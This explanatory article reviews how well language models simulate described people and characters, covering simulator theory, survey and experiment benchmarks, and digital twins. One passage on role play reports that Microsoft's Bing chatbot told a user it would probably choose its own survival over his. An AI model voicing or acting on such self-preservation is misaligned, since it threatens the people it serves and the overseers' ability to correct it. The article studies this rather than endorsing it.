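# Language models as simulators of described agents: how accurate they are and what they offer alignment

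## What does it mean for a language model to simulate a described agent?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a description of an agent, it can write what that agent would say or state what the agent would do. The description may be a one-line profile of a voter, the transcript of an interview with a real person, a character sheet for an invented detective, or a list of principles that an ideal adviser would follow. The simulated agent is the person or character whose behaviour the model produces, as distinct from the model itself. Social scientists use simulated agents as stand-ins for survey respondents, and developers of dialogue systems use them as stand-ins for customers. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, think a designer might also describe someone who behaves well and let the model act as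 that person, instead of writing a formula for good behaviour.

### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens w₁ … wₙ, it computes a probability for each possible next token, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). To produce text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains that making a chatbot from this process takes little more than a format that alternates the user's text with the model's and an opening passage that introduces the characters.

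The probabilities come from training. Developers take a huge collection of text, most of it written by people, and adjust the network's parameters so that it gives each actual next token a higher probability. They minimise −log P(token), averaged over the collection. A model does best on this measure when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs, so when a text could continue in several ways, the best prediction divides the probability among them. A network with only this training is called a base model. Developers train models this way to get the other abilities that good prediction requires, according to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). For example, a model needs some procedure for multiplying to correctly continue a worked solution to 347 × 28.

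A developer can turn a base model into a rough assistant without changing its parameters. Marks and colleagues mention an early prompt that contained fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant. The user's question came next, and the most probable continuation was another helpful reply. This is called conditioning, which means restricting a model's predictions to those that fit some given text. Post-training does change the parameters. Developers collect example replies, ratings from people or other models, or results on tasks, and adjust the network until the assistant's replies score well. Nearly every model the public uses has been post-trained.

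### A distribution over actions

Simulating an agent amounts to supplying one conditional distribution:

p(action | description, situation)

Suppose a language model has to predict whether Maria, a retired bookkeeper who checks every receipt and dislikes scenes, will speak up when a waiter overcharges her by two euros. Using invented numbers, suppose that 70 per cent of the people who fit this description are sticklers, who speak up 80 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent are avoiders, who speak up 20 per cent of the time. The model should then give a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 that Maria speaks up. Suppose the description also says that last year she kept a faulty kettle rather than take it back to the shop, which 10 per cent of sticklers and 60 per cent of avoiders would do. By Bayes' rule, the sticklers' share falls from 70 per cent to 28, and the probability that Maria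 speaks up falls to about 0.37. The situation in the restaurant is the same, but the prediction changes because the new sentence makes Maria more likely to be an avoider.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the same calculation for dialogue in general:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here c is the text so far, u is the next utterance, and z is the speaker's hidden state, such as emotions, beliefs and goals. The training text never labels z. The formula defines the correct probabilities but not how a network computes them. It also implies that a short profile determines little of z. Two runs from the same few traits can produce people who contradict each other on everything the profile omits. Kang and colleagues deny that this is a model error, since the experimenter has in effect sampled two different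 people who fit the profile. To keep a character consistent, the experimenter has to add newly revealed traits to the text or start from a long, specific life story.

*Heads or Tails* (2025) proposes a formal test for whether such a simulation succeeds. An observer translates the model's outputs into states of the real thing, and the simulation succeeds for that observer if the resulting distribution is identical to the one the observer expects of the real thing. The paper's example is a fair coin. Whether the prompt is "flip a coin", "toss a coin" or "simulate a coin", the model must give heads half the time and tails half the time. A model that always wrote "heads" would fail, although no single answer would reveal this. People are harder to check than coins, because nobody can put Maria in front of the same bill a hundred times. Researchers therefore have to estimate predictive fidelity,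 the closeness of simulated behaviour to that of the real agent or group, from groups of similar people or from the few answers that one person gave.

### Why a text predictor has to model authors

A language model can simulate a described agent only if training on text alone teaches it something about the people who wrote that text. Andreas (2022) argues that it does in *Language Models as Agent Models*, which opens with a toy experiment on an encyclopedia written by three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author, who writes only what they believe. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles of ten propositions each and trained a small recurrent network to predict them, without labels identifying the authors.

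The encyclopedia as a whole is incoherent, but its individual articles are much less so, and the network learned this pattern. Of the articles it generated, 31 per cent were consistent with an A-type author, 33 per cent with a B-type author, and the rest only with an O-type author. A linear classifier applied to the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author type with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas set the initial state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89 per cent of the time. So the network had formed a representation of the author that influenced what it wrote.

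Andreas argues that real text has a similar structure. People have beliefs and desires, form an intention to communicate something, and produce an utterance. Only the utterance reaches the training data, but a model that has to continue "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that…" will do badly unless it infers what else a person with that odd belief would say. For evidence from less artificial data, Andreas cites earlier work. In a network that Radford and colleagues had trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, one neuron tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and fixing its value by hand made the generated reviews favourable or hostile. Lin and colleagues asked a language model questions that invite popular misconceptions. About 38 per cent of its answers were truthful with a standard prompt, 58 per cent with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor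 Smith", and below 20 per cent with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. The last two prompts described a different answerer but gave no help with the questions themselves.

Andreas claims only that models *sometimes* infer *partial* representations of beliefs, desires and intentions, and the evidence supports about that much. The encyclopedia example is deliberately simple, and a neuron that represents liking trousers captures very little of a person. Later models handle richer cases. Marks and colleagues show a 2025 base model continuing a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job. The model has David write a lukewarm one.

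### Characters and the machine that produces them

In one of Andreas's examples, Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. If the prompt makes Pat a physicist, the model has Pat predict that they will fall at the same rate. If the prompt says Pat has never seen the demonstration, the model has Pat predict that the ball will land first, and then adds that Pat is wrong. Because the model's own output corrects the mistake, the mistake is Pat's rather than the model's.

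Shanahan and colleagues take their vocabulary for this from *Simulators*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer janus posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2022. The simulator is the base model plus the sampling loop, and the simulacra are the characters that appear when it runs. Janus compares the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern a student sitting an exam but do not themselves pass or fail it. Likewise, a goal or a gap in knowledge that shows up in generated text is first of all a property of the character.

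Training scores a model's predictions against the actual text, regardless of what the people in the text want. The essay argues that a pure predictor can therefore portray agents with any goals and at any level of competence, up to the limit of what it can predict. Janus calls this the prediction orthogonality thesis. It interests alignment researchers because the simulated agent's goals then come from the description rather than from a reward. The thesis assumes that training on prediction produces a network that only predicts, which nobody has established for large models.

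Shanahan and colleagues prefer to speak of role play, and they compare a base model to an actor who is improvising rather than one whose part was settled beforehand. At each point the model's output is compatible with many characters, and every new sentence rules some of them out. They apply this to an episode of early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. Fiction and ordinary dialogue are full of characters who talk like that under threat, and the model continued the conversation as such a character would. Shanahan and colleagues do not find this very reassuring, because a role-played threat has the same effects as a sincere one if the system can send email or move money.

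Their account is about base models, and they concede that post-training may make the simulator and the character harder to tell apart. Marks and colleagues argue that the distinction largely holds and that post-training refines one particular character, the Assistant, though they are unsure how complete this account is.

### Does the model have to run the agent?

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) objects to the idea, suggested by the word "simulate", that a model goes through an agent's thinking step by step. He argues that predicting a text is a different task from writing it, and often a harder one. Suppose a web page lists the product of two large primes and then the primes. The author started from the primes and multiplied them, but a model that sees the product first has to factor it to predict what follows. Similarly, a model has to anticipate mistakes that a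 person makes without foreseeing them. An actress who could foresee all your mistakes and perform them on stage would not be as error-prone as you are. Yudkowsky concludes that, because the models' task differs so much from being a human, it would be surprising if the trained models thought as humans do.

The example of the primes refutes the step-by-step picture, because re-enacting the author's work does not lead from the product to its factors. It is less clear whether the example shows that models are "not simulators" in any sense. One reviewer on the forum objected that Yudkowsky had argued only that the *training task* is prediction, which leaves open what the trained network is. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes the same confusion between task and network in people who dismiss models as mere predictors. Learning what happens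 inside the network takes experiments, and developers know rather little about it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) states that the company does not understand how its models do most of what they do.

Researchers partly understand how models track a character's beliefs. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave models short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, sometimes without seeing what the other does, and asked what one of them believes a container holds. They then copied internal activations from a run on a story where the correct answer was tea into a run on a story where it was coffee. When they copied activations at certain middle layers, the model answered "beer", the drink in the coffee story that held the same position as tea in the tea story. The activations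 had carried a position, which the model used to look up the drink. This is an efficient way to keep track of who believes what, and it doesn't involve retracing a character's reasoning. The stories were very simple, and the main tests used 80 cases that the model already answered correctly, so richer portrayals may work differently.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) shows more generally that next-token training leads transformers, the network design behind current language models, to represent estimates of the hidden states of whatever process generates their data. These representations carry information about the whole future of the sequence, beyond the next token. The formula of Kang and colleagues requires just such a running estimate of a hidden state, which a network can keep without re-enacting the process.

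The objection does not affect the definition of simulation as a distribution over actions, which concerns only outputs. Shanahan and colleagues likewise decline to say whether characters exist inside the network. The objection does mean that a convincing portrayal is no evidence that something person-like runs inside the model, and that a portrayal's mistakes do not mark the limits of the model's ability. In practice, learned regularities about people like Maria may not carry over to situations nobody has tested, whereas a faithful re-enactment of her mind would.

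### Three ways to ask about Maria

A user can put the two-euro case to a model in three ways. In enacting, the prompt describes Maria at the table and stops where she would react, and the model writes her reaction. Each run gives one action, so the user might repeat it a hundred times to estimate the distribution of her actions. In forecasting, the user gives the model the same description but asks how likely Maria is to point out the mistake. In self-report, the user asks the model to predict how often Maria would point out the mistake if the model played her a hundred times.

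The enactment and the forecast are accurate if they match how the real Maria behaves, while the accuracy of the self-report depends only on what the model does in the hundred runs. Suppose the real Maria speaks up in 62 per cent of such cases, the enacted Maria does so in 95 of the 100 runs, and the model replies "about 60 per cent" when asked for the forecast and again when asked for the self-report. Its forecast is then good, but its self-report is badly wrong.

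A game of twenty questions shows how a self-report can be wrong. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that agrees to think of an object and answers yes or no until the player gives up and asks what it was. The chatbot names an object that fits all its answers, but if the player regenerates that reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Its earlier answers had narrowed the set of possible objects, but it had not chosen one that it could report. They point out that a model could avoid this problem by first noting its choice in a hidden scratchpad, but the player could not tell from the final reply alone whether it had done so.

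Anyone who relies on simulated agents therefore needs to know how accurate the simulations are for groups, for individuals and for agents that have never existed. A designer who hopes to steer an AI system with a description also needs to know whether the description leaves out part of what they want. This kind of gap, called a specification error, is often found in rewards, the scores that reinforcement learning maximises. A description might contain one too, whether it is used in a prompt or in training. It also matters how far people can trust a model's answers about simulated agents and about itself, because this determines whether the model can serve as an oracle, an AI system that people use only to answer questions and whose answers they then act on.

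## How well do models predict what groups of people do?

Predictive accuracy is easiest to measure for groups, because when a few hundred people answer the same question, a researcher can compare the distribution of their answers directly with a model's forecast. Some studies test whether a model predicts the distribution of answers to a question. Others test whether it predicts how far the answers shift when an experimenter changes something.

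### Measuring the distance between two distributions

The usual measure for multiple-choice answers is total variation distance. If P(a) is the share of people who choose answer a, and Q(a) is the share that the model predicts, then

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σₐ |P(a) − Q(a)|

This is the share of predicted answers that would have to move to another option to match the human answers. It is 0 for a perfect forecast and 1 if the two distributions have no answer in common.

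A raw distance is hard to interpret, because a forecaster who knows nothing and spreads the answers evenly will do well whenever people happen to be evenly split. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, therefore compare the model's error with the error of the uniform distribution U, which gives every option the same share:

S = 100 (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

Suppose that 80 per cent of people would divert a runaway train onto a track where it kills fewer people, and 20 per cent would do nothing. The uniform forecast of 50/50 is off by 0.30 and scores 0. A forecast of 90/10 is off by 0.10 and scores 67. A forecast of 100/0 gets the majority choice right but leaves out the 20 per cent who would do nothing, so it is off by 0.20 and scores 33. A forecast of 20/80 is off by 0.60 and scores −100.

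The formula divides by zero when people split exactly evenly among the answers. For their published scores, Hu and colleagues divide instead by the average of TVD(P, U) over all the questions in a dataset, so that an error of ten percentage points lowers the score by the same amount on every question.

Total variation distance also ignores the order of the options. On a five-point scale, predicting "strongly agree" for people who said "agree" counts as large an error as predicting "strongly disagree". For numerical answers, *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which also measures how far along the scale the predicted answers would have to move to match the real ones. The paper adds that a small distance on either measure doesn't show that the model gave the right answers to the right people. A model that swapped the opinions of two equally large groups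 would still match the overall distribution exactly.

### Scores on SimBench

Hu and colleagues combined 20 existing datasets, with participants from more than 130 countries, into a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. The questions cover political opinions, moral dilemmas, gambles, personality items and guesses at facts. Each prompt describes a group, such as people aged 30 to 49 in a certain survey, and the model predicts what share of the group chose each option.

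Of the 45 models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with a score of 40.8, which means it closed about two fifths of the gap between an even split and the real answers. GPT-4.1 scored 34.6, and most of the models scored below 20. Ten scored below zero, which means their predictions were less accurate than an even split.

Scores grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so each doubling in size added about the same number of points. Longer reasoning added almost nothing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell to 39.5 when it had 4,000 tokens to reason before answering, and OpenAI's o4-mini gained about one point at high instead of low reasoning effort. Hu and colleagues suspect that reasoning leads models to predict that people will be more rational than they are, since many of the real participants answered by rule of thumb.

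Across eight models, the scores correlated at 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, but at only 0.48 with a test of competition mathematics. This fits the idea that predicting what groups do depends on knowing a lot about people and societies. However, eight models is a small sample, and the larger ones tend to be better at most things, so the correlation does not show that knowledge is the cause.

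Scores varied widely between tasks. Models were best at predicting stated opinions and self-descriptions, and worse at predicting choices between gambles or in moral dilemmas. They also did worse on specific groups than on whole populations. On the same questions, scores were 9.9 points lower for groups defined by level of religious practice than for the general population, and 1.2 points lower for groups defined by gender. Hu and colleagues had picked questions on which groups differ most, so these drops are probably near the upper end of what a user would see.

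### Instruction tuning and disagreement

Instruction tuning is the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They sorted the questions by normalised entropy, which is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if the answers spread evenly over all options. On questions where people largely agree, tuning raised scores by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which for a yes-or-no question is a split of roughly 76 to 24. On the most divided questions, the tuned models did worse than the base models.

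Hu and colleagues explain this by what each kind of training minimises. With p for the distribution of human text and q for the model's, pretraining minimises

D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

Each term is weighted by p, so the model has to cover everything people say. Tuning by reinforcement learning minimises the reverse divergence, Σ q log(q/σ), where σ is a distribution that favours highly rated replies. These terms are weighted by q, so leaving out a reply adds little to the sum, and the model can concentrate on one good reply. A statistical decomposition of the results is consistent with this. It attributes a gain of 6.5 points directly to tuning, probably because tuned models follow the instructions better, and a loss of 1.7 points to their narrower answers.

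Some of the difference between base and tuned models may come from how they were asked. Hu and colleagues read the base models' forecasts from the probabilities of the option letters, but asked the tuned models to write down percentages. Each type of model got the method that suits it. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that models come much closer to human distributions when asked for the whole distribution than when asked for single answers. The steady decline with disagreement is harder to explain by the methods, since they were the same at every level of entropy.

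Training on human behaviour is another way to improve a base model. Centaur, a Llama model that researchers fine-tuned on a large collection of psychology experiments, scored 8.5 on SimBench, compared with 16.6 for the ordinary tuned version of the same base model. Unlike that version, Centaur improved while keeping the base model's ability to predict divided answers. Nobody has yet combined the gains from the two kinds of tuning.

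### Models from 2026

The strongest models on SimBench date from 2025. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on their successors. It tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its scores aren't comparable with SimBench's. Most of its twelve tasks use records of people playing economic games online or answering a personality questionnaire, and its main measure for groups is the Wasserstein distance between the model's distribution of responses and the human one. Huang and colleagues also resampled the human answers to estimate how small this distance could be, given chance variation among people. On average, the distance for the best model on each task was 4.6 times this minimum.

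Newer models did not reliably beat older ones. In predicting how people open a game, Claude Opus 5 was off by 26.7 and GPT-4.1, released in 2025, by 27.5. DeepSeek V3.2 was off by 16.9, with a floor of 2.0. When the models could see a player's earlier rounds and had to predict the next, GPT-4.1 had the smallest distributional error of all 20 models (6.9), and GPT-5.6 Sol was off by 16.1. In one game, players try to name the number closest to two thirds of the group's average guess, so winning requires predicting what the group will guess. GPT-4.1 won 17 per cent of its sessions against recorded human players and GPT-5.6 Sol won 10 per cent, although GPT-5.6 Sol is a much better reasoner.

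The leading general models predicted the average answer fairly well. Claude Opus 5 missed it by about a quarter of a human standard deviation. But its predictions varied less than people's answers, with a standard deviation only 53 per cent as large. The figure was between 54 and 70 per cent for the other general models that Huang and colleagues examined, and 93 per cent for Centaur.

Centaur ranked second of the 20 models at predicting distributions and eighteenth at predicting individuals. Predicting a group requires only p(y | c), the distribution of behaviour y in context c, while predicting one person requires p(y | x, c), where x is everything relevant about that person. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on about 650,000 behavioural records, which improved the models' group forecasts by 46 to 63 per cent but their individual forecasts by only 4 to 12 per cent.

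Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, found that as they added details to the profiles of simulated people, the model guessed more individuals correctly, but the simulated distribution sometimes moved further from the real one. Simulating more people did not help much either. The gap between the distributions settled after 50 to 100 people, because a larger sample reduces random variation but not the model's bias.

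Wang and colleagues' results on model size disagree with SimBench. When the models were given no profile, the total variation distance for party preference was 0.27 for the instruction-tuned version of the largest Qwen3 model but 0.67 for GPT-4.1. Across eleven models, they found no consistent link between accuracy and size or general ability. They had the models answer the question once for each respondent, whereas Hu and colleagues described a group and asked most models for percentages. Larger models may well be better at estimating how a group would answer, even if the answers they give by default are no more accurate.

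### From distributions to effects

Social scientists often care less about how many people hold an opinion than about what changes it. In an experiment, they assign people at random to conditions and measure the effect, which is the difference in outcomes between conditions. A model can predict this effect correctly even if it gets both distributions wrong. Suppose 40 per cent of people support a policy, and 45 per cent do after reading a message. One model predicts 60 and 65 per cent. Each of its distributions is off by 0.20, but its effect of five points is right. Another model predicts 42 per cent both times. Its distributions are off by at most 0.03, but it predicts no effect.

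In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Argyle and colleagues gave a language model demographic descriptions and compared its predicted survey answers, such as votes, with real ones. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies* (2023), Aher, Arriaga and Kalai simulated participants in four classic experiments, changing little more than the surname and title from one participant to the next. The largest model reproduced the main findings of three, including Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, in which an experimenter tells people to give a stranger electric shocks. In the fourth, people guess obscure quantities and their errors partly cancel out, but most participants simulated by recent models gave exactly correct answers, such as 660°C for the melting point of aluminium.

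*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) used GPT-4 as the participant in 154 experiments from psychology and management. Of the effects that the original studies had found, GPT-4 reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects and 47 per cent of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later version of the 2024 study tested several models, which also produced significant effects in up to 83 per cent of the cases where people had shown none. A model that produces significant effects in nearly every case will reproduce most real ones, so a high replication rate alone is weak evidence that a model predicts people accurately.

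A correlation across many effects is more informative, because it measures whether the model can predict which treatments have larger effects than others. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) covers 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and about 119,000 participants. GPT-4 simulated how various Americans would respond in each condition, and the predicted effect was the difference between the average responses. These predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation was lower in a second collection of 15 megastudies,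 which are large experiments that test many treatments at once, but pooled expert forecasts were no more accurate there.

### HumanStudy-Bench and the two ways to fail

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, found a much less favourable result. They rebuilt 12 well-known studies, including work on framing, anchoring, trust games and first impressions, put simulated participants through the full procedure, and applied the original statistical tests to the simulated data. They tested ten models, each in four versions: with no description, with an instruction to act as a human participant, with demographic details, and with a life story added to those details.

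One of their scores measures whether the simulation leads to the same conclusion as the human study. Liu and colleagues convert each test result into a probability π that the effect exists, starting from even odds. With π_h for the human data and π_a for the simulated data, the score is

π_h π_a + (1 − π_h)(1 − π_a)

The score is the probability that the human and simulated populations both have the effect or both lack it. If the human data give the effect a probability of 0.95 and the simulated data give it 0.90, the score is 0.86. If the simulated data give it 0.10, the score is 0.14. Simulated data that favoured neither hypothesis would score 0.5 whatever the humans did. Gemini 3 Flash with demographic details had the best average in the main comparison, 0.497, so no combination of model and description did better on average than uninformative data would.

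The other score measures agreement on the size of effects, using Lin's concordance coefficient, which is a correlation with a penalty for differences in average and spread. If three human effects are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the simulated ones are 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, the correlation is 1 because the proportions are right, but the concordance is only about 0.36 because every simulated effect is double the human one. No entry in the main comparison scored above 0.252. Gemini's best version for conclusions scored 0.130 on size, while a small Mistral model with no description did better on size (0.248) and much worse on conclusions (0.259).

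Demographic details improved agreement on conclusions for nine of the ten models. Longer life stories did not improve it further on average, and only telling models to act as a human made some of them worse. Liu and colleagues also report that expensive flagship models did not do better, but they mainly tested small or cheap models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano, so this is weak evidence about the strongest models.

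Differences in the tasks and the scoring help explain why GPT-4 did well on 70 survey experiments while newer models did so badly on 12 classic experiments. The survey experiments mostly show people a text and ask for their opinion, and models also do best on this kind of question in SimBench. The classics include strategic games and judgements in which people make characteristic errors. The scoring matters because exaggerating every effect by the same factor does not lower a correlation over hundreds of effects, but it does worsen a model's results on Liu and colleagues' measures.

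### How an effect comes out the wrong size

GPT-4 predicted effects that were too large, around twice the real ones according to the economist Steve Bickley's 2026 commentary on Ashokkumar and colleagues' study. The model could often predict which of two messages would work better, but not whether the difference would be large enough to matter.

Such an error can come partly from a model's answers varying too little. Researchers often report effects as Cohen's d, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation. If a message moves people's answers by 0.3 points on average and the answers have a standard deviation of 1, d is 0.3. If a model predicts the same shift but only 53 per cent of the spread, as Claude Opus 5 did on average in BehaviorBench, d rises to 0.57. In one study that *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) used as a test, three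 frontier models gave answers with no variation within conditions.

Simulated effects can also be too small. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) reconstructed an experiment in which five people discuss a decision and can identify the best option only if they share what each of them knows. An AI facilitator led the human groups to discuss 2.9 more of the 30 facts. Groups simulated with Claude Sonnet shared information so freely that they discussed 27.2 facts without a facilitator, so the increase could be at most 2.8. The facilitator added 1.0, which was in the right direction but smaller than the effect in human groups.

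A model can also forecast an effect without simulating anyone. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of economics studies and asked for the expected effect and its uncertainty. For 862 effects from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The line relating its forecasts to the reported effects had a slope of 0.86, where 1 is ideal, so its forecasts of effect size were far better than GPT-4's. The studies and the method both differ from those of Ashokkumar and colleagues, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the newer model and how much from asking for a forecast directly.

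### Studies the models cannot have read

All these results could partly reflect memorisation. Models are trained on text that includes journal articles, textbooks and news reports about famous experiments, so they can repeat a study's result without predicting it. Aher and colleagues tried to avoid this by writing new materials for three of their four experiments, including a scenario that resembles Milgram's. This prevents a model from repeating the exact numbers, but it may still recognise the type of experiment and reproduce the behaviour expected in it.

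Unpublished results are a better test of whether a model is predicting or remembering. Many of the experiments in the archive of Ashokkumar and colleagues had not appeared anywhere when GPT-4's training data ended. For these studies, Hewitt and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.90 between GPT-4's predictions and the actual results, slightly higher than for the whole archive. If GPT-4 had been relying on memory, the correlation should have been lower for the unpublished studies.

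Vivalt used the same approach with newer models. Each model forecast only results that became public after its stated cut-off date, without access to the web. Vivalt also asked the models whether they recalled any of the results. They recalled none from the 39 papers that met these conditions, but did recall some from papers that Vivalt had excluded because of earlier publicity. The benchmark comparison is also fairly robust to undetected leaks. A few badly forecast papers account for much of the total error, so removing a paper that a model had already seen would hardly change that total.

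These tests rule out memory of the particular study. They don't show that a model can predict something unlike anything in its training data, since a new experiment on political messages resembles hundreds of old ones. Predicting from similar studies is good enough for many uses, because a forecaster is supposed to learn from earlier studies. The 12 studies in HumanStudy-Bench are among the most widely described in psychology and economics, and the simulated participants still failed to reproduce them, so knowing about an experiment evidently does not make a model act like the people in it.

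Few researchers check whether models are answering from memory. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies that compared language models with human participants. Only one of those studies tested the models and human forecasters on new scenarios.

### What would justify using simulated answers as evidence

Most researchers validate a simulation by showing that it matches people in some studies, then trust it in related studies where they have no human data. Hullman and colleagues call this heuristic validation. They accept it for exploratory work, such as finding a confusing question or choosing which of many messages to test on people, because the experiment with real participants that follows can expose the model's errors. They reject it as a basis for confirming a hypothesis.

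Their main reason is that a model can be accurate on average and still distort the quantity under study. Suppose people on the political left donate 20 euros to a charity on average and people on the right donate 24, while a model predicts 21 and 23. Each prediction is off by only one euro, and if the groups are equally large, the predicted overall average of 22 is exactly right. But the predicted difference between the groups is 2 euros instead of 4, because the model's errors depend on political affiliation. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled 90 per cent of cases correctly, but an analysis based on those labels had a bias of about 30 per cent. Its 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time.

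Following work by Ludwig and colleagues, they set out two conditions under which simulated answers could replace human ones. First, the model must not have been trained on any of the scenarios the researcher wants to generalise to. Second, replacing the human answers must not change the averages that define the quantity of interest, such as the difference between left and right in the example. Researchers can meet the first condition by using studies newer than the model. The second is much harder to establish, because doing so requires already knowing the result that the simulation was meant to estimate.

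Human data have limits as a standard too. The experiment with the AI facilitator had 70 groups in each condition, and its effect of 2.9 facts had a standard error of 0.81. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* calculates that, with this much uncertainty in the human result, no independent simulation could show agreement to within less than 1.33 facts (1.645 × 0.81), which is almost half the effect. A researcher therefore has to decide beforehand how close a match must be, and check that the human study was large enough to show a match that close.

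Hullman and colleagues recommend that researchers who want firm conclusions combine the two sources by statistical calibration. In its simplest form, the researcher simulates N people, recruits n real ones, and also has the model predict each real person's answer. The estimated average is

(1/N) Σ f(x̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

where f is the model's prediction, x̃ⱼ describes a simulated person, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the description and actual answer of a real one. The second term measures the model's average error and removes it. If 10,000 simulated people donate 22 euros on average, and 200 real people donate 1.50 less than the model predicted for them, the estimate is 20.50. This works even with a badly biased model, provided that the real people are a random sample of the population in question.

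The model's quality then determines how many fewer participants the researcher needs. When N is very large, the uncertainty depends on the variance of the errors yᵢ − f(xᵢ) divided by n. If the variance of the errors is a quarter smaller than the variance of the answers, 150 participants give the same precision as 200 would without the model. If the errors vary as much as the answers do, the researcher needs just as many participants as without the model.

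## How well do models predict what one particular person does?

Calibration of this kind reduces the number of participants a study needs only if the model can predict how people differ. If it predicts the same donation for everyone, its errors vary as much as the answers do. Digital twins, each a simulation of one real person built from data about that person, are also meant to capture these differences. Companies already sell them for market research, and *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) mentions proposals for twins that would negotiate, work or date on their owner's behalf.

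### What counts as a good score

A model's accuracy at predicting individuals is meaningful only when compared with a no-information baseline, the accuracy a forecaster can reach without any data about the person. Suppose 80 per cent of a restaurant's customers would keep quiet about a two-euro mistake on the bill. A forecaster who knows nothing about any of them can be right 80 per cent of the time by predicting "keeps quiet" for everyone, so a model that is right 82 per cent of the time is only slightly better at predicting individuals. Researchers use random guesses, the most common answer, or the same model with an empty profile as the baseline. Random guessing is usually the easiest to beat.

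The top of the scale also needs a correction, because people do not always give the same answer twice. Researchers ask the same people the same questions again, often two weeks later, and measure how well the two sets of answers agree. Many then divide the model's accuracy by this retest accuracy.

The division can flatter a score, as figures from Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, illustrate. They asked 2,058 Americans about 500 questions on their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They then gave a model most of each person's answers and had it predict the others, which came from a pricing study and from classic experiments on judgement and choice. For a yes-or-no question, accuracy was 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a numerical one it was

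1 − |predicted answer − actual answer| / range of the scale

The twins' accuracy was 71.7 per cent and the participants' own retest accuracy was 81.7 per cent, which gives a ratio of about 88 per cent. But random guessing reached 59.2 per cent, and dividing that by 81.7 gives 72 per cent. A normalised score of 88 is thus much less impressive than it looks, since a forecaster with no information at all starts at 72. Using both corrections, with A for the model's accuracy, B for the baseline and R for the retest, gives

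(A − B) / (R − B) = (71.7 − 59.2) / (81.7 − 59.2) ≈ 0.56

So the twins covered a little over half the distance from random guessing to people's own consistency.

Retest accuracy is a benchmark that predictions can exceed. Someone who picks the same option nine times out of ten will agree with their own earlier answer only 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), because either answer can be the odd one out. A forecaster who always names the usual option would be right 90 per cent of the time.

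### Agents built from two-hour interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known attempt to simulate individuals. An AI voice interviewer interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on social issues. The participants also took surveys and played economic games for real money, then repeated both two weeks later. To simulate each participant, Park and colleagues put the interview transcript in a model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

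The first version of the study became famous for a score of 85 per cent on the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes that this figure was normalised and that agents with only demographic details scored about 70. The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5 and reports raw accuracy on 150 questions. The last two columns below show those results normalised in each of the two ways, with the most common answer as the baseline.

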